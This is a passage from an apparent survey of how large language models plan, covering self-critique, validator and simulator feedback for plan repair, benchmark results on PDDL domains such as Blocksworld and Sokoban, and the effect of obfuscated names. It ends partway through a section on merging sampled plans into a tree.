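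The most successful critique prompt requires the PDDL domain file, but anyone who has that file and the task file can run VAL, which is faster and sound. Bohnet and colleagues argue that self-critique is for tasks where no such checker exists, such as planning a holiday. But Gemini gained only 0.7 or 9.4 points when the descriptions were in ordinary English, and even those descriptions came from a fully specified task. A household robot may have to work from an incomplete description, where self-critique would be most useful but the evidence for it is weakest.

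### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model can criticise its plan before it answers, without a second prompt, but studies in mathematics suggest that it often just repeats its first answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that more than 90% of reasoning models' reflections confirmed their first answer. This is fine when the first answer is right, but *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them afterwards, and all five corrections were to formatting. Prompting the model for fuller reflection could help, as a more detailed critique prompt did in Blocksworld.

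Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, looked at plans while the model was still reasoning. They paused it at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On a separate copy of the text, the model wrote out its plan so far, and VAL checked it. The model then continued from the pause without seeing the result. They tested three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen on 100 tasks in each of five domains.

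When the plan so far contained an impossible action, the largest model changed the plan by the next pause 37% of the time. Otherwise, it added to the faulty plan or left it alone. It changed plans without an impossible action only about 9% of the time, so it did respond to faults. But it responded slowly, taking nearly four more pauses on average to get from an impossible plan back to an executable one.

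The model could also find a correct plan and then lose it. In Miconic, a domain about a lift carrying passengers, the largest model failed 32 of the 100 tasks, and in 27 of those it had a correct plan at some point while reasoning. This happened in only 2 of 54 failures in the other four domains, so the problem may be specific to Miconic. The method of reading out plans agreed with human readings of the reasoning at only 87.5% of 128 pauses, so some of the faults may have come from the readout. Still, stopping the largest model as soon as VAL accepted a plan raised its overall success from 82.8% to 88.6%, with no other feedback.

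Training can make models better at abandoning a bad start. Beresnev and colleagues used a validator to label failed attempts, then trained a model to go back to the last step from which the plan could still be saved. Its success rate in Blocksworld was 13 percentage points higher than with training on correct solutions alone. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, also concludes that large-scale fine-tuning can enable self-correction.

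Xu and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current models. GPT-5's 1,729-step plan doesn't show how well a stronger model catches its own mistakes, because VAL checked only the finished plan.

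## Which outside feedback helps a model repair a plan?

Stechly and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 its first error helped far more in Blocksworld than just telling it that its answer was wrong, but made almost no difference in the other kinds of task they tested. Studies from 2026 have tried many more kinds of feedback, and a few also compare feedback with trying again without it.

### From a bare rejection to the distance left

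Take the second draft from the ball example: move to 2, pick up A, move to 3, pick up B, move to 4, drop A, drop B. The robot has one gripper, and balls A and B must both end up in room 4. A program that checks this draft could send back any of these messages, with the least informative at the top:

| Kind of feedback | Example message |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | The plan is wrong. |
| First failed action | Action 4, pick up B, can't run. The gripper is holding ball A. |
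| First failed action with alternatives | As above, and: possible actions here are move to 1, 2 or 4, and drop A. |
| Every fault | Action 4: the gripper is holding ball A. Action 7, drop B: the robot is not holding ball B. Goal: ball B is not in room 4. |
| State after each action | After action 3: robot in room 3, holding ball A. Balls B and C in room 3. |
| Distance left to the goal | Six more actions needed after action 2, and still six after action 3. |

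Listing every fault is less useful than it seems. All three faults here have the same cause, and the checker could find the last two only by skipping the impossible action and guessing what the world would look like afterwards. For this reason, Kumar and Cohen ignore everything after the first impossible action.

Only the distance message flags action 3. A validator does not flag that move, because the robot is allowed to carry ball A into room 3. But the move does not bring the robot closer to the goal, and it leads directly to the failure at action 4.

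Computing the exact distance to the goal requires solving the rest of the task. A program that could do this after every action wouldn't need a language model, because it could keep choosing actions that reduce the distance. An estimate like the one that guides Fast Downward takes less computation, but it can be wrong.

### A simulator that reports each step

Göbel and colleagues tested feedback that shows the state after each action. They connected Claude Haiku 4.5 to a PDDL simulator, where it could list the possible actions, run one, see the new state and whether the goal was met, and return to the initial state. For comparison, the same model wrote whole plans and started over after each failure, with no feedback. Both methods and Fast Downward had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks.

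| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 |
| Model acting step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 |
| Model writing whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 |

Using the simulator helped solve three more tasks, but took 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. It didn't help on one group of ten harder tasks, where the stepwise agent solved two and the whole-plan method solved five.

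The stepwise agent gave up on six tasks because it judged them unsolvable. The whole-plan method solved four of them. The other two must have been solvable too, because unstacking every block and rebuilding solves any ordinary Blocksworld task.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to what the simulator's feedback leaves out. The simulator confirms that an action ran, but not that it helped, so the model has to assess its own progress. For example, an agent that carried ball A into room 3 would get a success message whether or not the move helped. They contrast this with programming, where a failed test shows that something is wrong regardless of the model's own assessment.

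They also found that on the 49 tasks that every method solved, the stepwise agent's plans were no shorter than the whole-plan method's. They would have expected shorter plans if the model had used the feedback to improve them, so they suspect that it mostly recalled familiar Blocksworld solutions.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A test would need a simulator that also reports an estimated distance to the goal, which they propose as a next step. Acting one step at a time also left less time for new attempts than the whole-plan method had, so the comparison mixes the benefit of feedback with the disadvantage of fewer restarts. With one small model, one domain and one run per task, a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

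### Repair guided by a validator

Other studies from 2026 report larger gains from a validator that checks complete plans. *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM-GRCR, which adds a diagnosis to VAL's report. For each precondition that fails, a program looks for the action that should have made it true. It then reports one of three causes: no action makes the precondition true, the action that does comes too late, or another action undoes it before it is needed.

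In the ball example, the gripper starts empty, action 2 fills it, and action 4 needs it to be empty. The diagnosis would name action 2 as well as action 4, so the feedback would include the source of the error.

A second model then edits the plan by inserting, deleting, replacing or reordering actions. The researchers trained it on correct plans that they had deliberately damaged. Both models are versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. Liu and colleagues tested them on 480 tasks from eight planning domains.

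| Critique rounds | Tasks solved | Share | Remaining failures fixed in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 392 | 81.67% | – |
| 1 | 409 | 85.21% | 17 of 88 |
| 2 | 424 | 88.33% | 15 of 71 |
| 3 | 436 | 90.83% | 12 of 56 |

Each round fixed about a fifth of the remaining failures. Fresh attempts usually bring smaller and smaller gains, so the steady rate is weak evidence that the diagnosis helped. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the first model with three more attempts and no diagnosis, so we don't know how many of those 44 tasks it would have solved on its own.

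Using feedback to edit only the faulty part of the plan gained 44 tasks over three rounds, compared with 32 for rewriting the whole plan and 35 for rewriting both the plan and the reasoning behind it. Rewriting did better in the first round and then levelled off. This is some evidence for editing only the faulty part, at least with a model trained to do it.

*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. One program looks for badly written actions, VAL runs the plan, and a goal recogniser infers which of several possible goals the actions seem to serve. If that isn't the real goal, the model receives a warning, which is a rough signal about the plan's direction. The model gets up to five rounds of feedback.

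With precise feedback, GPT-4o rose from 35.5% to 69.5% on PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, Claude 3.5 from 54.8% to 83.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 99.1% to 100%. When names were obfuscated, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rose only from 0% to about 4%, while DeepSeek-R1 rose from 43.3% to 65.5%. The feedback did little for models that could hardly plan in the domain without it.

The 34-point gain for GPT-4o overstates the effect of feedback. In a second Blocksworld comparison by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 53.3% on its own, 55.0% with the PDDL translated into English, and 69.5% with feedback added, so the feedback loop raised the score by 14.5 points. That gain also includes any effect of the extra attempts. In tests by Stechly and colleagues, fresh attempts alone raised GPT-4's score by 28 points, though with 15 attempts instead of five or six.

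Zhang and colleagues also found that revision could make a correct plan incorrect. When the loop stopped at the first correct plan, 71.3% of tasks ended with a correct plan. When it kept revising to find a shortest plan, that share fell to 63.2%, while the share of shortest plans rose from 50.7% to 54.7%. A loop can easily avoid this loss by saving the first correct plan before it looks for a shorter one.

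### Scoring plans that fail

Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, keep a collection of candidate plans and have a model edit one of them in each round, as in artificial evolution. Each new plan goes through a series of checks that stops at the first failure: whether it is written correctly, whether VAL can run it, and whether it reaches the goal. If a plan has $n$ actions and the first $k$ of them run, its score is

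$$0.1 + 0.7\,\frac{k}{n}$$

unless it is correct, in which case it scores 1. Higher-scoring plans are more likely to survive for further editing.

In one example, the goal was a stack with yellow on pink and pink on orange. The model saw only obfuscated names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, but ordinary names make its four drafts easier to follow:

| Draft | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
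| 1 | Tried to pick up orange while holding pink. 3 of 10 actions ran. | 0.31 |
| 2 | All 16 actions ran, but the plan put yellow on pink and later took it off again. | 0.80 |
| 3 | Reached the goal after 8 actions, then carried on and failed. 9 of 14 ran. | 0.55 |
| 4 | The first 8 actions of draft 3. | 1 |

Draft 3 reached the goal before its failed action but still scored lower than draft 2. The score measures how much of a plan can run, which is a poor guide to how close the plan came to the goal. A long plan of harmless, pointless moves would also score 0.80. VAL's message about draft 3 included the failed action and the missing precondition, but not the fact that the goal had already been met.

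With Qwen3-32B, EvoPlan solved 99.7% of 300 ordinary Blocksworld tasks, compared with 86.7% for a single attempt, and used about 1.5 times as many tokens. But most of EvoPlan's complexity may be unnecessary. On 100 obfuscated tasks, a simple loop that kept repairing one plan with the same feedback solved 88, while two runs of EvoPlan solved 82 and 74. EvoPlan's plans were shorter, averaging 1.25 actions more than necessary, compared with 2.24 for the simple loop.

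### Learning from the first error

Kumar and Cohen use feedback before the real tasks begin. A model attempts 60 practice tasks, and a program finds the first impossible action in each plan and works out which actions were possible at that point. These go into the prompt for all later tasks as short examples, such as "at (3, 4), the possible moves are north and south". The model then gets one attempt at each new task, with no checker.

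For DeepSeek V3, these examples raised success from 33% to 89% on a small grid with two rooms, and from 48% to 66% in Blocksworld with five blocks. To see whether it mattered which errors they corrected, Kumar and Cohen ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 mazes for each of these conditions:

| Examples taken from | Success with a drawn map | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| The first error | 57% | 30% |
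| Every error | 56% | 28% |
| The last error | 46% | 18% |
| Random correct steps | 51% | 8% |

Correcting every error was no better than correcting only the first. Examples based on the model's mistakes were far more useful than random ones without a map, but only six points better with one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The examples mostly taught the model which actions were possible and much less about which to choose. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 46% of DeepSeek V3's plans contained no impossible action, but only 20% reached the goal. In the grid and maze tasks, some examples also showed the best move where the model had taken a detour, so the gains on those tasks partly reflect information about how to reach the goal. The Blocksworld examples had no such hints.

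### Better feedback or more attempts?

Liu et al., Zhang et al. and Nukapotula et al. all compared their loops with a single attempt. None of them tested the same number of fresh attempts without feedback, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback. Göbel et al. compared feedback with fresh attempts given the same amount of time, though not the same number of tokens, and found little difference.

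Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, held the number of attempts fixed and changed only the feedback message. Their models played 50 short text adventure games, each needing two main steps, with up to four calls per game.

| Message after a failed plan | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of the failed command | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
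| Failed command quoted as well | 18 | 9 |
| Up to 12 permitted commands listed as well, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Telling a model where its plan had failed hardly helped unless it also got a list of what it could do instead. More attempts didn't make up for the missing list. On 15 of the games, raising the limit from four calls to eight didn't improve results for models that were given only the number of the failed command.

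In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The list of permitted commands included "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model won by using that command in its next plan. Some of the list's benefit may come from showing the model the exact wording the game accepts. A robot planner whose prompt already lists every skill by name would probably gain less.

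Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result in *Seeing Is Not Planning*. (This is not the Li who led the work on equilibrium sequence modelling.) In their railway puzzles, the model adds track to a board so that several cars reach an engine in the right order without colliding. It submits a complete layout, and a simulator then moves all the cars at once.

GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, solved 22.8% of attempts at 180 puzzles with its first answer. Li and colleagues then took the same failed answers and continued from them with different kinds of feedback, allowing five answers in all:

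| After each failure | Solved within five answers |
|---|---|
| Fresh start, no feedback | 36.5% |
| Bare rejection | 36.1% |
| Type and place of the error | 35.4% |
| Up to three states before the failure, as text | 37.8% |
| The same, as images | 39.6% |

Even the images' lead over fresh starts could be due to chance. It also disappeared when each method could use 40,000 tokens per puzzle. Fresh starts then solved 40.6% of the puzzles and images solved 39.1%.

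The model did use the feedback. Its first revision removed the reported fault in 175 of 417 cases with images, compared with 70 for fresh starts. But 132 of those 175 revisions failed somewhere else, as draft 2 did in the ball example. One piece of track can affect every car, so a repair that helps one car often blocks another.

This may explain why the two studies disagree. In the text games, a list of permitted commands often contained the right replacement, and the rest of the plan could stay the same. Delivering balls one at a time is closer to the text games, while several robots sharing a narrow corridor would be more like the railway. The result may also differ for stronger models. On a larger set of puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol later solved 72.6% of those it had first failed, while Terra solved 26.6% of its own failures. However, Li and colleagues compared feedback with fresh starts only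 for Terra.

Two other comparisons favour detailed feedback. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) had models write general rules for moving around a grid where moves sometimes slip sideways. In one case, the checker reported that the rules had a 0.187 chance of avoiding a moving obstacle, while the task required 0.7. It also gave the collision risk of each possible move from a state where many runs failed. The model's next version excluded the risky moves. This kind of feedback produced acceptable rules for more environments than independent restarts did.

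In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), about planning for machines with several components, simplifying the messages lowered the success rate of all three models tested, and removing the chance to replan lowered it further.

### What a validator can't catch

All this feedback is only as good as the description behind it. If the domain file leaves out a locked door, more rounds of repair won't reveal it. Ray and Goyal saw the same problem in a small programming test. All 15 of one model's programs passed the only test the loop could run, so the loop never triggered a repair, even though one program failed the full set of tests.

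A wrong description can also cause a validator to reject good plans and return harmful corrections. Kumar and Cohen measured the effect of bad corrections by corrupting some of their examples at random. Success in the mazes fell from 55% with clean examples to 48% when a tenth were corrupted and 35% when half were. Errors in a domain file may do more damage than these random ones, because the validator repeats the same false correction every time the same situation comes up.

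The goal can be wrong too. In 75 of the 134 household tasks in one set used by Nukapotula and colleagues, the goal and the action descriptions used different words for the same thing, such as "hot" and "heated". Those 75 tasks were impossible as written, and Fast Downward solved only the other 59. EvoPlan uses a model to match up the words first, and it solved 98.5% of the 134 tasks. But VAL then checks plans against the translated goal, so if the model matched the wrong words, VAL would accept plans for the wrong task.

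The risk is greater when a model writes the whole PDDL description. Outside tools help it write valid PDDL. Without most of its feedback tools, *PDDLCoder* produced invalid PDDL for 11% of problems. But the tools can't establish that a valid file describes what the user asked for. PDDLCoder therefore has a model read the finished plan and suggest corrections to the PDDL, and this check has the same weaknesses as other uses of a model as a judge.

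People also leave out wishes that seem too obvious to mention. Someone who wants two balls in room 4 probably doesn't want them left in the doorway, or a robot that brushes past people on the way. Nukapotula and colleagues try to recover some of these wishes from recordings of people driving robots along pavements. Their program learned limits such as keeping at least 0.48 metres from any obstacle, and it checks the robot's planned route against them separately from VAL. It can learn limits only on what the recordings measure, such as speed and distance, so a plan that leaves a ball in the doorway would still pass. The robot would also detect a locked door only when it tried to open it.

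## How large a task can a model plan alone?

Feedback helped least with models that could hardly plan without it, so even a loop with a perfect validator depends on the quality of the model's own drafts. From 2022 to 2024, most researchers who tested those drafts strictly concluded that models couldn't plan. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) used tasks from the International Planning Competition because a model might handle everyday chores just by recalling how people do them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for such tasks were correct. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 small Blocksworld tasks, but only one of the 600 when the actions had misleading names. A classical planner treats both versions identically, so Kambhampati and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was retrieving partly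 memorized plans. They also argued that a model can't be reasoning properly if it spends the same time on each token, however hard the question.

A model can get round that last objection by writing more tokens before it answers, as OpenAI's o1-preview did. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, October 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld tasks, 52.8% when the names were misleading and 37.3% when they were random strings. Size was now the main obstacle. On 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Of 100 tasks that had no solution, it recognised only 27 as impossible and wrote complete plans for 54.

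### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reported that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle passes a certain size. The four puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi; Blocksworld; a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places; and River Crossing, in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may be together. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each made 25 attempts at every size.

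Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to almost zero on larger ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 discs, which take 255 moves. Near the point of failure, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the reported failures to the experiment's design. Shojaee and colleagues had counted as failures River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions also exceeded the 64,000-token output limit, which at about 10 tokens per move is enough for 12 discs but not 13. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 discs, several models nearly always got it right,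 though there were few trials.

The output limit can't directly explain failures with 8 discs, because listing the moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that models cut their answers short well before the limit, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the first wrong move with 8 discs came at around move 40, so the models had made a mistake rather than stopped early. They also restricted River Crossing to solvable sizes. The models still mostly failed with three or more pairs, even though three pairs take only 11 moves.

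*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, supported each side on a different puzzle. It kept answers short by asking for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, yet the model still began to fail at around 8 discs. In River Crossing, however, the model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which needs up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where the puzzles are much smaller but allow far fewer correct solutions.

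The failures continued in newer models. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles and reported sharp drops in performance as the puzzles became more complex (*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*). They argue that a model following a real algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop suggests that the model relies on brittle shortcuts.

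But a steady error rate can produce an abrupt drop too, because every extra disc doubles the number of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, the formula $s^L$ gives these chances of finishing:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |

The point at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed is better evidence of brittleness. Shojaee and colleagues found that it made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The standard solution for 12 discs begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10, so a model following the method should have got equally far in both.

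None of this sets a fixed limit on how many Tower of Hanoi moves a model can complete. In an experiment by Meyerson and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker model, completed more than a million moves. The model gave one move per call, and voting removed the errors.

### Frontier models on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues ran the largest published test of model-only planning, which they updated in 2026. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. The prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and they checked the plans with VAL. They also made an obfuscated version of the tasks by replacing every name with a random string.

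| Model or planner | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI's score on this test rose from 20 to 205 in four months, between the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Most of the increase probably comes from training GPT-5 to reason at length, which GPT-4.1 does not do.

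Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but that lead is too small to show that it is clearly the better planner. With only one attempt per task, luck affects the scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random ones, though random names shouldn't make a task easier. A safer conclusion is that the best model did about as well as the best planners on these tasks, which would still have seemed very unlikely in 2024.

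Several of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for Miconic, the lift domain. About a year earlier, o1-preview had rarely managed plans of 28 steps.

### Where models still trail

The totals conceal large differences between domains. In this table, the last column gives the highest score among the three classical planners.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Best classical planner |
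|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 45 | 45 | 38 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 44 | 38 | 31 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles | 25 | 10 | 21 |
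| Rovers | Collect samples and images with several rovers | 16 | 14 | 34 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 15 | 15 | 22 |

Corrêa and colleagues note that models do especially well where the same actions repeat, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to the gate, and each spanner works only once. Many classical planners guide their search with an estimate that ignores the facts an action deletes, so it doesn't account for the worker being unable to go back for a spanner. A model needs only one rule, to pick up every spanner on the way. In Childsnack, a model can repeat the steps of making a sandwich, putting it on a tray and serving it, as long as it saves the safe ingredients for the children with allergies.

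Miconic is just as repetitive, since the lift can always carry passengers one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails the planners there mainly because they solved every task. It still solved 80%, a higher share than in any of the five domains below Miconic in the table. Its failures may come from the length of the plans, since LAMA's had up to 1,438 actions.

In Sokoban, the robot can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (October 2026) has a test set for this problem. In its puzzles, some pushes that the rules allow can make the puzzle unsolvable, though this becomes apparent only several moves later. Checking the preconditions of every push doesn't prevent these mistakes, and no rule as simple as "pick up every spanner" avoids them all.

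Models also seem to have trouble keeping track of position. *SokoBench* (January 2026) used a simplified Sokoban that included straight corridors with almost no choices. Even advanced reasoning models struggled when the solution was more than 25 to 30 moves long. They miscounted squares, lost track of earlier positions and made impossible moves. Access to a PDDL parser, validator and solver helped only slightly.

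The low scores in Rovers are harder to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 tasks with ordinary names and 15 with random ones, so the vocabulary was not the obstacle. Finding routes can't be the whole reason either, because Transport also requires it and the model's score there was close to the planners' scores. Perhaps Rovers is difficult because the rovers aren't interchangeable. Each has its own equipment and its own map of where it can drive, so a pattern that works for one job may not work for the next.

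Corrêa and colleagues left out two domains that are closer to a household robot's work: Barman, about a robot bartender, and Tidybot, about a robot clearing up a house. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, included both when they tested nine models on 93 older competition tasks. GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking did best, each solving 63.4% of the tasks, while Fast Downward solved all but two. The models did well with blocks and lifts but badly in Barman, where glasses must be clean before the robot fills them, and in Tidybot, where objects block one another. All nine models are older than GPT-5, so newer models may do much better.

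### What random names reveal

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026) measured how predicate and action names affect planning. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open-weight model, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks, changing only how many of those names were replaced with meaningless ones. The model solved 27 tasks with ordinary names, 19 when half were meaningless, and 16 when all were. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were badly formed or couldn't run as more names were replaced.

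Stronger models depend less on meaningful names when they plan. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, obfuscating the names reduced the number of tasks solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5, and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's reduction should have been much closer to 100% if models could plan only by recalling text about blocks and lifts, as many researchers believed in 2024.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised some familiar tasks despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing. It regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Obfuscation lowered its score by 7 points in both groups, from 104 to 97 across the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 across the four it didn't. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the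 domains it didn't recognise.

This doesn't rule out every kind of help from training. All eight domains are old and public, so the model may have learned methods that suit them and may apply those methods without naming the domain. A better test would use domains invented after the model was trained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. The same limit could matter for any very long plan. For a plan of 1,000 actions, it allows about 65 reasoning tokens per action, enough to note what the action changes but not to explore many alternatives.

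### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) suggests why models have improved faster at some kinds of planning than at others. The study broke planning down into eight kinds of question and tested models on 130 of each. The models were open-weight, came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, and had up to 27 billion parameters.

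Some of the questions are about a single step or a given sequence of steps. In the ball example, these would include which actions the robot can take now, what the state will be after a move, and where a plan first goes wrong. Others depend on everything that could happen later, such as whether ball B can ever reach room 4. Answering a question of this second type might also involve naming a landmark, a fact that must become true in every correct plan. If ball A starts in room 2 and must end up in room 4, one landmark is that the robot is in room 2.

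Huang and colleagues then looked for the smallest number of separate abilities that would account for the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best fit had two, with

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2),$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the model's two abilities, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty on each. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a model that is weak in one ability can't make up for it with the other.

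Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were much better at checking actions and states, but no better at reasoning about what is reachable. Giving models files to record visited states and dead ends didn't improve their reasoning about reachability either.

Another experiment tested whether the models could use information about reachable states if they had it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of one set of reachability questions correctly, and 70.0% when it was given a complete list of the reachable states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it got 35.4% right, mostly because its programs described the task incorrectly.

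The evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker than the evidence that models struggle with reachability. With two abilities instead of one, the formula's accuracy on held-out answers rose only from 84.7% to 86.1%. The complete list of states also did not improve the score on landmark questions, which went from 53.8% to 52.3%, so the second ability may be several abilities.

Spanner and Sokoban fit this distinction. In Spanner, the planner only needs to follow a simple rule and check each action carefully, whereas in Sokoban it has to work out whether the goal is still reachable after a push. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Sokoban score rose only from 11 to 15 tasks, while the Miconic score rose from 20 to 36.

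Floortile fits less well. Its robots can't cross painted tiles, so a careless plan can cut them off from tiles they still have to paint, yet the score rose from 4 to 25. Painting the tiles in a sensible order avoids this problem, so the newer model may have found a rule instead of getting better at judging which tiles are reachable. Huang and colleagues tested no model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

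### Cost, plan quality and later models

In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the models had far more computing power than the classical planners, and no time limit beyond what their providers set. Even on easy Blocksworld tasks, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per task in the 2024 tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, while Fast Downward took 0.12 seconds.

Anyone who can afford to run a frontier model can also afford to run several planners at once. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, the total from taking the best planner in each domain, compared with 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on every task would have solved at least 279, because they are good at different domains.

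The test also didn't reward short plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks, even when parts of them were already right. GPT-5's record plan of 1,729 actions had at least 291 more than it needed, since LAMA solved all 45 Miconic tasks with no more than 1,438 actions each. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test optimal planning, where they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

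There seem to be no results on the same 360 tasks for models released since Gemini 3.1 Pro, and results on other tasks are mixed. *PlanningBench* (May 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named test set from 2022, consists of planning problems with many constraints instead of PDDL tasks. GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting satisfied every constraint in 63.17% of the problems, compared with 53.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 31.70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4's average pass rate was 92.35%, so many of its failed answers must have been nearly right, but a single mistake can make a robot's plan fail.

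Newer models also still struggle with long chains of reasoning when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a test with circuit problems, which aren't planning tasks but need many exact steps in a row. At a depth of 15, Sol 5.6 solved ten out of ten and Opus 4.8 solved six. At depths of 127 and 255, both models' accuracy collapsed. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten shallow problems and were much more reliable on the deep ones.

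## How can the search be made smaller?

A robot planner can hand the search for a plan to a program, as the models did with the circuit calculations. It can also make the search smaller beforehand, for example by ignoring most of the objects in the building or by planning one part of the task at a time.

### Merging sampled plans into a tree

A planner that asks a model for one action at a time has to send the description of the house with every request. Hu, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Planner*, send it only once. Before the robot moves, the model writes 25 or 50 complete plans from a single prompt. A program then merges plans that begin with the same actions. If balls A and B must go to room 4, three sampled plans might give this tree:

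```
start
 |-- move to 2, pick up A
 |     |-- move to 3, pick up B, move to 4, drop A, drop B
 |     |-- move to 4, drop A, move to 3, pick up B, move to 4, drop B
 |-- move to 3, pick up B, move to 4, drop B,
       move to 2, pick up A, move to 4, drop A
```

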